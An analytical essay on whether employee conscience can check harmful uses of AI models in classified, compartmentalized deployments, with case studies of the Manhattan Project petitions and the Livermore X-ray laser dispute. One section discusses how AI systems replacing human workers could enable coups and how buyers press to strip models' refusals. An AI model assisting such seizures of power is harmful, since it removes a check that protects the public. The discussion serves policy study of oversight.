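# Can Employee Conscience Act as a Check When AI Work Is Compartmentalized?

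## What compartmentalized AI work is and what an objection needs

Compartmentalization means dividing work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. Governments have long run weapons and intelligence programs this way, and AI companies now supply models to the secret networks these programs use. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier AI developer on the government's classified networks. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work in February 2026.

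Most of the people who built these models cannot learn what the agencies do with them. Technology workers have sometimes changed what their employers sell by objecting, refusing or leaving. It is much less clear that they can do so when the use is secret. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company to turn down all classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

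### Government secrets and company secrets

A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust a person with secrets up to a given level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A clearance alone gives access to very little. The holder must also have a "need to know", meaning that their duties require the particular information. For the most sensitive programs, managers must also "read in" the person, usually with a briefing and a further nondisclosure agreement. Two engineers with the same Top Secret clearance can therefore share an office for years and know nothing about each other's work.

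Companies also need a clearance to support classified projects. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued that ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. A facility clearance does not clear the staff, who each need their own. A supplier to classified networks therefore has some cleared employees, who may see part of how the model is used, and a much larger group who train, test and sell it without seeing any of that use.

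AI developers also keep secrets from their own staff for reasons unrelated to government. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had adopted a practice called "information tenting". Only people formally read in to a project may work on it or discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, which adds that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of o1, a model developed under the codename Strawberry, which those working on it could discuss only with colleagues who also had access. These accounts all derive from the *Financial Times* report, which relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The general account is believable, though its details are second-hand. The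 reported motive was fear of theft, heightened by suspicions that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a rival model on OpenAI's output.

An employee who breaks a company's secrecy risks dismissal and a lawsuit, while someone who gives classified information to a journalist risks prison. A company can lift its own secrecy whenever it likes, but its chief executive has no authority to lift the government's. Even managers who wanted to tell uncleared employees how an agency uses the company's model could not lawfully do so.

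### What the supplier can see after delivery

How much anyone at the company can know depends first on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can log every prompt and answer, within whatever privacy terms it has agreed to. It can also run classifiers (programs that score text for signs of misuse) on that traffic, replace the model, or close the customer's account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards of this sort, which detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene.

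OpenAI says it has kept similar powers in a classified setting. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with a "safety stack" (a set of technical safeguards around the model) that OpenAI runs and updates itself. Cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers stay "in the loop", and the company can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms. For an objector, the important detail is how much of the department's traffic those employees will see, and OpenAI does not specify it.

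In a connected private cloud, the machines sit in the customer's own building and the supplier manages them over a network link. Google sells such a product, Google Distributed Cloud connected, and offers its Gemini models on it. The supplier can use the link for maintenance and updates, and potentially to withdraw the service. The data that leaves the building depends on the configuration and the contract and need not include prompts, so a supplier might know that the machines are in use without knowing what they are used for.

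Even when a log exists, the supplier may be unable to read it. The Department of War accesses Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, through partner companies' platforms. A monitoring tool there records a risk score for each prompt, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access the scores and that the tool cannot intervene.

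An air-gapped network has no link to the outside. Google describes the air-gapped version of its product as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity" and tells customers that they host, control and manage it on their own premises. Updates have to be brought in by hand, and the supplier cannot switch the product off remotely. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains that Google could not see the queries, the outputs or the decisions that people make with them.

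In the litigation over Claude, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch" for it, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic had every reason to say so, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage military systems. The evidence is still unusually firm, because the government had every reason to disprove it and the California court found it unrebutted. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A deployed model does not change by itself, so Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The court called the usage policy, the list of things the department agreed not to do with Claude, "a purely contractual limit".

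The supplier does keep some influence over the next version. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a separate government action against Anthropic. It reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new model, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block military uses (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Whatever happens to the ruling, the court seems right that each round of training shapes the model's behavior. This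 gives the employees who train the next model something to withhold, because the customer needs their work, yet they may know nothing about how the customer used the last one.

### Five conditions

An objection works as a check if it makes a harmful use less likely, smaller or shorter. For that, the objector must know about the use and have a standard to judge it by, a channel for raising the objection, leverage and protection.

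Sight means knowing what the system does and to whom, and an employee can have more or less of it. An engineer who repairs a slow database for a military customer may see file formats and traffic volumes without learning what the files are for.

An employee who can see how a model is used still needs a standard to support an objection: a law, a contract term, a published company principle or a professional rule. Without one, the employee has only a feeling of unease, which a manager can easily dismiss. "Any lawful use" terms, which let the government use a model for anything the law allows, remove the contract as a separate standard. An employee who thinks a use is wrong must then show that it is also illegal, or appeal to a principle that the employer never wrote into the contract. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government interprets the law first,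 and often alone, while the contractor's remedy may come months or years later.

An objection needs a channel, meaning a way to reach someone who can act on it. In classified work, that person must also have permission to hear it. An employee cannot take a classified concern to an uncleared manager or to a company ethics board whose members lack access. An inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing within an agency, may have access but no authority over the company.

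Leverage is the pressure that objectors can exert by refusing, leaving or speaking. It depends on how hard they and their employer are to replace. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff that he expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. If he was right, a walkout at one company might only change which company supplies the Pentagon.

Protection covers the objector's job, clearance and liberty. Losing a clearance can end a career in the field even when no one brings charges. Protection also affects how many people come forward, since most employees weigh the likely penalty before they speak.

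How much each condition matters depends on what the objector does. Refusing a task requires leverage above all, because the organization can usually give the task to someone else. An objector who argues internally keeps their access and can be corrected if they have misunderstood, but the argument can go on indefinitely without result. Resignation is hard to ignore when the person is senior or has a rare skill. After leaving, though, they can no longer see what the program is doing, and their nondisclosure agreement still binds them, so they may be unable to explain why they left. Disclosure to a journalist or another outsider can create leverage where the insider had none, but it offers the least protection and requires the most sight, since an outsider will want details.

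Objecting to a known use also differs from objecting to being unable to know how a system is used. A person who says "this system selected the wrong targets" makes a claim that others can check and that, if true, points to a remedy. The Google signatories instead objected that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Uncleared staff can make that objection in large numbers without breaking any secrecy rule. But it names no victim, and an employer can answer it with an assurance that nobody outside can test. It also has different natural remedies, either giving more access to someone the staff trust or doing no classified work at all.

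### How much the number of informed people matters

Suppose N people know about a harmful use and each independently objects with probability p. The probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one objects is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.5%, or one person in 200 (an invented figure to show the arithmetic), the chance of at least one objection is about 99% with 1,000 informed people and about 10% with 20. An even chance takes roughly 140 people. For the group of 20 to reach 99%, each member would need about a 21% chance of objecting, some forty times the original figure. A company may have thousands of employees working on a model, but N counts only those who know about the use, and compartmentalization reduces that number without the company having to dismiss or persuade anyone.

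The assumptions are poor in ways that matter. First, the people inside a compartment are not a random sample. The government screens them, managers choose them, and those who dislike the work tend not to apply. If selection lowers p to 0.1%, the chance for a group of 20 falls to about 2%. Selection could raise p where a program needs independent-minded experts, but counting on that would be rash.

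People also influence each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mood in an organization allows dissent. If it does, each person has a 5% chance of objecting, and otherwise nobody objects. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one objection is now only about 10% among 1,000 people and about 6% among 20. If everyone takes their cue from the same few leaders, a large informed workforce can lose most of the advantage of its numbers, making it a much weaker safeguard than the simple formula suggests.

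An objection may also fail. If each objection has a one-in-ten chance of stopping the use, again independently, then among 1,000 people there is a 99% chance that someone objects but only about a 39% chance that an objection stops the use. Among 20 people, those chances are 10% and about 1%. The other four conditions largely determine how likely each objection is to succeed.

### When AI systems do the work

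Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could shrink the number of potential objectors much further. In the past, a small group trying to seize a state needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, and some attempts failed because too many of them refused. If AI systems can do the same jobs, the group no longer needs those people's consent.

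The reasoning applies well beyond coups. Suppose an agency needs 200 analysts to read intercepted messages, and later needs ten people to supervise software that reads them. If p is 0.5%, the chance of at least one objection falls from about 63% to about 5%. Compartmentalization keeps people in their jobs but uninformed, while automation removes the people the agency could not keep uninformed because their work required reading the messages.

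The main reply is that an AI system can refuse too. Developers already train models to decline certain requests, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend rules against AI systems assisting coups. A refusal trained into a model stays with it, even on an air-gapped network where the supplier's employees can't see how the model is used and so can't object.

How far this helps depends on who decides what the model will refuse, and buyers have been pressing for less refusal. In 2025 Anthropic said that its national security models refuse less when they handle classified material (The Washington Times, 2025). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman interprets the instruction as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. She also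 describes a draft clause for civilian contracts that would forbid AI systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. In addition, a thousand copies of one model are closer to one potential objector than to a thousand, because they share the same training, and if that training removes the refusal, none of them will object.

A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a leader who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI and has fewer people left to control it. A cautious government might therefore keep informed staff in the work for its own safety. But their job would be to catch malfunctions, and they might have no channel for objecting to a system that did exactly what its operators ordered.

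## The Manhattan Project scientists who objected to using the atomic bomb

In the summer of 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, tried and failed to stop the government from using the bombs on Japan without warning. Their petitions survive in public archives, along with their managers' covering notes and the Army's internal memos, so readers can trace the objection through a compartmentalized program almost day by day.

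### Who knew about the bomb

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, insisted on strict compartmentalization. The history *The Manhattan Project* puts the workforce at about 130,000 at its peak, most of whom built or ran factories. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, workers saw huge quantities of material go into the plants and nothing come out, according to a local newspaper article that Gest quotes in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Many workers quit, commonly over pay or living conditions. The surviving petitions about the bomb's use came from laboratory staff. Most production workers did not know they were making a bomb, so their silence does not show that they approved.

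Groves could keep a machine operator from knowing what the machine produced, but a chemist who had to isolate plutonium needed to know a good deal about it. Gest, then a young researcher in an Oak Ridge laboratory, calls the claim that only a few senior people understood the project "ridiculous mythology." The staff of the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory (a cover name) worked on producing the bomb's fuel, and many knew exactly what it was for. Leo Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist, had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to atomic power.

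Even these scientists knew little about the plans for using the bomb. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. But officials discussed Germany as a first target in May 1943 and apparently rejected it, according to an article from IEER, a research institute. David Hawkins, an assistant to the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, said that his colleagues had no idea of this. In April 1945 Groves wrote in a briefing for the new president, Harry Truman, that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" (memo reproduced in Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Compartmentalization had kept the scientists from learning that the planners did not share their reason for the work.

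### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project in December 1944 after learning that Germany was not developing a bomb. Officials threatened to arrest him if he discussed his objections, so he said he was returning to Europe to rejoin his family, as Kirstein (2001) recounts in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*.

The project lost one physicist, Rotblat, and continued. His departure might have had a larger effect if it had led his colleagues to ask whether their own reasons for working on the bomb still held, but the threat of arrest kept him from explaining why he left. Seven months later, Szilard's petition started from the same premise, that Germany's defeat had removed the danger that justified the work. There is no way to know how many people would have reached that conclusion in December if Rotblat had been free to speak.

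### The Franck Report

The Chicago scientists learned of the government's plans from Arthur Compton, the director of their laboratory. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, chaired the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy. At the start of June 1945, it recommended dropping the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The preferred target was a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. Compton believed that scientists should take part in such decisions, and *The Manhattan Project* describes the flurry of activity after he briefed his staff on June 2.

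James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, led a committee of seven that produced *The Franck Report* nine days later. The report (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly from the consequences for the United States. It warned that other countries could have their own bombs within ten years, and that only an international agreement could then prevent an arms race. Other governments would be reluctant to trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and used it by surprise, so the committee wanted the bomb demonstrated in a desert or on a barren island.

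The committee wrote that using the bomb on Japan afterwards might be acceptable if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. Kirstein stresses this passage because Compton left it out of the covering note he sent to Washington on June 12. Compton described the committee there as wanting to outlaw any use of the bomb in war, and he added that delay would cost lives.

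Stimson's advisers then asked four physicists to consider how to use the bomb: Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. On June 16 this scientific panel acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed about a demonstration, but said they could propose none likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation on June 21. Five days later Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, gave him a summary of the report's arguments.

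The objectors had a channel that got their case to senior people within about two weeks. Its weakness was that it went through Compton, who had briefed the scientists, wrote the note introducing their report, and sat on the panel that rejected the report's main proposal.

### The petition

Szilard had been trying to reach the president since early 1945. He obtained a letter of introduction from Einstein, but Roosevelt died in April before Szilard could meet him. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, then refused to give Truman a memorandum from Szilard, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

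On July 3 Szilard began collecting signatures. In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, fifty-nine people at Chicago asked Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Szilard then softened the text to widen its support. In the final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated July 17, the signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

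Seventy people at Chicago, including Szilard, signed the petition. Another 85 or so at Oak Ridge signed related petitions, some of which called for a warning or a demonstration. Together they were about one in 800 of the people on the project at its peak, but the share was far higher among people who knew about the bomb. The Chicago poll described below implies that the laboratory groups that took part had roughly 225 academic staff. Seventy signers would be about three in ten of them, though some may have fallen outside that count. The government had chosen these people for rare scientific skill, and the result was a small compartment with an unusually high rate of dissent. Signing a petition is a mild step, though, and fewer people might have agreed to stop work.

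Szilard thought that secrecy increased the duty to speak. In his letter accompanying the first version of the petition (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he told colleagues that the public did not know about the choice facing the country, so those who had worked on the bomb "alone are in a position to form an opinion". He admitted that the petition was unlikely to change events but said that it mattered to go on record anyway.

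Some people who knew about the bomb strongly disagreed with Szilard about its use. At Oak Ridge, two scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition accusing Szilard's group of endangering the project's security. Parker had separately urged Compton to support using the bomb without warning, partly because he thought it would impress the Soviet Union.

### The Chicago poll

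In July 1945 Compton also had Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the laboratory, ask the staff how the country should use the weapon. Each person read five options and put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the groups he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
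| Use the bomb in the way most effective militarily for a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Give a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
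| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a deputy to Groves, added the top two rows and concluded that 61% favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. A 1960 magazine report instead added the two middle options that allowed full use later, and found that 72% wanted a demonstration first. Gest considers this reading correct. In *On July 4, 1945*, Greg Mitchell counts more than 80% for a demonstration only.

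The dispute is over what 69 people meant by a "military demonstration in Japan". Kirstein notes that the phrase could suggest a limited attack on a military target with few civilian casualties, but that officials often used it as a euphemism for bombing cities. Nobody asked the voters which they meant. Mitchell's description goes too far, since most of those he counts accepted full use if Japan still refused to surrender. Under any interpretation of the phrase, only 15% chose the option closest to the government's plan, and only 13% opposed any military use in the war.

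### From Chicago to a locked file

Colleagues pressed Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. On July 19 he gave Compton the signed copy in a sealed envelope and asked that only someone authorized to open the president's mail read it. Compton wrote a covering memo to Nichols on July 24. Nichols sent the papers to Groves by military courier the next day, and claimed in an accompanying letter that, taken together, they generally supported the existing plans. He recommended forwarding them to the president "with the proper comments", hoping to keep scientists with political ideas within approved channels.

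Groves kept the papers for about a week. They reached Stimson's office on August 1, and Harrison put them in the secret file. According to the museum, Stimson was still in Europe then, but Kirstein writes that he had returned from the Potsdam conference of Allied leaders. In a 1946 memo, Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote that the papers went no further because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to speak through the scientific panel, and the president was out of the country. Burr concludes that Truman never saw the petition. The first bomb destroyed much of Hiroshima on August 6, while Truman was on his way home.

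The distance to Potsdam was a poor excuse for the petition's delay. Groves's report on the July 16 bomb test, dated July 18, reached Stimson there by courier on July 21, as Wellerstein recounts in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. A petition handed over on July 19 could have arrived before July 25, when the Army issued the order to bomb Japan. Groves's delay came after that order, but Truman could still have suspended the order, and he did halt further atomic bombing on August 10.

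Officials also limited how many people could sign the petition. Eugene Wigner, another Chicago physicist, took it to Oak Ridge, where military authorities stopped its circulation because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Szilard also sent it to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, so the people who designed the bombs did not get the chance to sign. Teller later said Oppenheimer had told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Gest, who worked through the archives, found no formal ban by Oppenheimer and mentions evidence that Teller never really disagreed with Oppenheimer.

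When Szilard tried to publish the petition in August 1945, Groves had it reclassified, and it stayed classified until 1958. An officer told Szilard that readers might infer there had been dissension that might have slowed the project's work. Szilard had said that the petition contained nothing secret. The officer's explanation tends to support him, because it concerned the Army's reputation and identified no technical fact that needed protection.

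### What it cost the signers

In his July 4 letter, Szilard told colleagues that they could speak without risking life or liberty, unlike Germans who might have protested against the Nazis. That same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him in 1943. Evidence that Szilard had revealed secrets could have supported an Espionage Act charge. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", though Szilard had complained that compartmentalization went too far. Groves's and Cherwell's letters appear in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

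Szilard escaped punishment, but what happened to the others is less clear. Officials later compiled lists that marked the Chicago signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who edited the online text of Szilard's petition, infers that the lists were for administrative retaliation, while Kirstein sees continued surveillance but no evidence of a purge. The museum reports that few signers went on to work in the weapons industry, in many cases because they could not get a clearance. Others still objected to weapons work and may not have wanted it, so the low number alone is not a reliable measure of retaliation.

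### Did secrecy defeat them, or did officials disagree?

Secrecy stopped the petition and kept the scientists from Congress, the press and the public, where they might have found allies. But Stimson and his advisers already knew from the Franck Report, which they had in June, that some scientists wanted a demonstration. Krepon (2011) writes that they found the report unpersuasive.

Officials also heard a similar case from Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, who sat on the Interim Committee and had more access than any of the Chicago physicists. On June 27 he urged the government to warn Japan before using the bomb. According to Kirstein, his proposal would have delayed the bombing by only two or three days, but it still failed. Given Bard's access, it is difficult to blame compartmentalization for that failure.

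Historians disagree about whether Truman made a real decision or simply let existing plans proceed. His first full briefing on the bomb lasted no more than 45 minutes. On July 25 he wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one", and Wellerstein argues, against most scholars, that Truman sincerely believed this. If so, the person with the power to stop the bombing did not know that the target was a city. The first version of Szilard's petition might have helped to correct him, since its signers called atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities". The final text, softened to attract more signatures, omitted that phrase.

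Even so, the final petition would have been easy for Truman to answer. On July 26 the United States, Britain and China publicly demanded Japan's surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction", without mentioning an atomic bomb. Japan's prime minister said his government would ignore the demand. Truman could have claimed that he had met the petitioners' conditions, and they would have had to argue that the terms lacked detail, for instance about the emperor's future. Kirstein concludes that Szilard did not differ significantly from government policy. This understates their disagreement, because the signers also wanted the president to make a new moral judgment before any use of the bomb.

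The scientists had little leverage by then. They made arguments and signed a petition, which did not threaten to stop work. A strike at Chicago in July would have come after other people had built the bombs. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many components the project needed. The physicists had been hardest to replace earlier, when most of them still believed they were racing Germany.

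The evidence suggests that Stimson's circle heard the scientists' main argument and rejected it, while secrecy kept the scientists' own version from Truman. Delivering the petition promptly would probably not have prevented the bombing, because Truman's closest advisers had already made up their minds and he could easily have answered the petition. Wellerstein's account of what Truman believed is the best reason to doubt that conclusion.

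### The fight over civilian control

Once the bombs had made the project public, the scientists could address people outside the government, but the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, wrote to Szilard that Japan's surrender did not change the restrictions on releasing information. The scientists turned to who should control atomic energy in peacetime. Congress was considering the May-Johnson bill, which the scientists thought left the military too much power, and later the McMahon bill, which put civilians in charge.

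Szilard became one of the leaders of the campaign for civilian control. Eugene Rabinowitch, the main writer of the Franck Report, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in January 1946 he asked the Army to declassify the report. Its release would show that scientists had recognized the political dangers before Hiroshima. The Army agreed after making changes, and the *Bulletin* printed the censored version in May. Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that several of the cuts had no technical justification. In one deleted sentence, the committee feared that an early, unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany". "Nascent" is Wellerstein's best reading of a line that the censors typed over and crossed out.

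Congress passed the McMahon bill in 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army. Scientists who had failed to delay the use of the bomb had helped to change the law. Legislators could now act on what the scientists said, and needed their help to understand a subject that few other people knew. Even Ballantine, who had accused Szilard's group of endangering security in July, signed a petition in September criticizing Groves for publicly dismissing the risk that other countries would build bombs.

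The scientists could now speak publicly, but the war was also over, and they were trying to influence a choice that Congress had not yet made. Their success was also only partial, because the international control that the Franck committee had wanted most never came about, and the 1946 act kept information about nuclear weapons secret by law.

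## The weapons-laboratory manager who disputed claims for the X-ray laser

The nuclear secrecy that Congress wrote into the 1946 act still applied four decades later, when weapons designers disagreed about the X-ray laser. In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the government set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars, to look for a way. One early hope was the X-ray laser, which would draw its power from a nuclear bomb exploding in space. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* describes thin rods, each aimed at an enemy missile, that would turn the bomb's energy into beams. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the University of California ran for the Department of Energy, was trying to develop the laser.

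Roy Woodruff managed nuclear weapons design at Livermore, including work on the X-ray laser. Edward Teller, whom Oppenheimer had talked out of circulating Szilard's petition in 1945, had since led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped found the laboratory. Teller no longer ran the laboratory, but senior officials in Washington read his letters.

### Teller's letters and Woodruff's drafts

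On December 22, 1983, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff saw the letter only because someone leaked him a copy, according to the journalist Deborah Blum in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1989). The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later reconstructed the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

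Within six days Woodruff had drafted a correction. He wanted to replace Teller's phrase with "solid qualitative agreement", which meant that the results matched the predictions less closely, and to tell Keyworth that the laser was not ready for engineering. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who had already been briefed on the program and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Teller said that the test had answered the basic scientific question of whether an X-ray laser could work, and that to a theoretical physicist the rest was engineering.

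Teller went much further a year later, in letters to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He described Super-Excalibur, a proposed laser far brighter than the original design, Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles flew into its field of view. Super-Excalibur was then mainly a theory, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test.

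Woodruff thought Batzel had promised to show him anything else Teller wrote, but he learned of these letters through another leak. In a draft to Nitze dated January 31, 1985, he wrote that even Excalibur's brightness could not be reached that century at current funding. Reaching it sooner would take about $150 million a year for several years, and a full weapon would cost several billion dollars more. He called it "not impossible, but very unlikely" that anyone would ever build something close to Teller's desk-sized module.

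Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He told GAO that he did not dispute Woodruff's technical comments but objected to a laboratory manager discussing budgets with an arms negotiator, because budget requests should go through the Department of Energy. He also thought that nothing in Teller's letters contradicted the laws of physics and that the letters contained plenty of qualifiers. The budget objection was reasonable, but Woodruff could have met it by cutting a few sentences. Batzel instead wanted him to make his case in person.

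Woodruff did so on February 7, when he spent about two hours with Nitze and went through Teller's letter in detail. He left nothing in writing. He never raised the matter with McFarlane, because he assumed Batzel would object to that letter too. In April, Teller's protégé Lowell Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, using test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey.

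A university spokesman later summarized Batzel's position: Woodruff could say what he wanted as a scientist, but only Batzel could speak for the laboratory. This restrained Woodruff more than Teller, who wrote as an individual and needed nobody's approval. Woodruff managed the program, so a letter from him looked official and needed Batzel's approval. As a result, Nitze had Teller's claims in writing but could only remember Woodruff's corrections. George Dacey, one of two investigators the Department of Energy appointed, concluded that Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with Woodruff's views in writing.

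### Resignation and grievance

Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985 but stayed at Livermore. He explained in a later letter that remaining in charge "lent my personal technical credibility" to what Teller and Wood were saying. His resignation withdrew that endorsement, but the public did not hear of the dispute for another two years. Woodruff's deputy, George Miller, eventually succeeded him. Miller agreed that the laser had not been ready for engineering, but the laboratory had lost the manager who was pressing the point.

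The letter was a personnel grievance that Woodruff filed with the university in April 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) reports the grievance's main charges. Woodruff had moved temporarily, at his own suggestion, to a small unit that analyzed foreign weapons. He alleged that Batzel then downgraded him to analyst, an entry-level position, and ordered that he be given no visible assignments. GAO did not examine the grievance, so its report neither supports nor undermines these charges.

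The university was not a promising place for Woodruff to complain. Blum reports that its president, David Gardner, never met him. A senior vice president, William Frazer, did meet him before the 1986 Reykjavik summit on arms control, and Woodruff warned that the White House was getting biased information about SDI. Frazer acknowledged that he did not pass the warning on. The summit collapsed over SDI, but passing on the warning might not have changed the outcome, since Nitze had heard Woodruff's case the year before.

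In October 1987 a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI released Woodruff's grievance, which they had received anonymously in the mail. They also released a memo in which a university employee-relations official suggested steering Woodruff toward a version of his complaint so cumbersome that it "wouldn't sell" on *60 Minutes*. Woodruff confirmed that the copies were genuine but called their release "totally inappropriate".

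Woodruff later regained a senior job, running the lab's work on verifying Soviet compliance with arms treaties. In the summer of 1988, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore and warned scientists against airing such disputes in public. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab," he said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff had already argued his case inside the lab for nearly two years before he resigned. He told the paper that he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him in his new job, and that he had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable. He eventually moved to Los Alamos, according to Hardman (2016), in *UC Berkeley*.

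### What the auditor found

GAO compared Teller's and Wood's statements with those of the laboratory's official representatives, including Woodruff, and found official statements similar to most of the disputed claims. Some of this evidence counts against Woodruff. About two weeks after drafting his first correction, he told Keyworth and others in a memo that two of the three test results were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, which is at least as strong as Teller's phrase. But he added that nobody could judge the laser's potential as a weapon without more experiments.

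The comparison is weaker evidence against his second objection. GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard and did not determine whether they were correct. Officials began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness goal shortly after Teller's letters, so Teller's influence may explain some of the resemblance. GAO did not search the official records for anything resembling the most extravagant claim, the one about the desk-sized module. When a House committee asked Batzel in February 1986 whether quantitative data supported that claim, he said there were none.

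Livermore's scientists disagreed about the accuracy of the disputed statements. Most who gave GAO an opinion on the timing thought it "conceivable or not impossible" to achieve Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years, which is a low standard for advice to an arms negotiator. John Foster, the department's other investigator and a former director of Livermore, reported that the officials who received the claims did not feel misled. They were used to hearing experts promote visionary technology. Their view counts in Teller's favor, though people who have accepted a claim are not the best judges of whether it misled them.

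Five of the eight scientists GAO interviewed said it had misrepresented them, according to Hardman, who draws on the papers of faculty critics. A congressman asked GAO to retract the report. GAO refused, replying that it had accurately reported what the scientists said at the time, though some might have changed their opinions since, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. By then, staff of another congressman, John Dingell, had begun their own inquiry. The Scientist also reported that after visiting the laboratory in March 1989, they accused university lawyers of harassing employees before and during interviews, which the lawyers emphatically denied.

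### What outsiders could check

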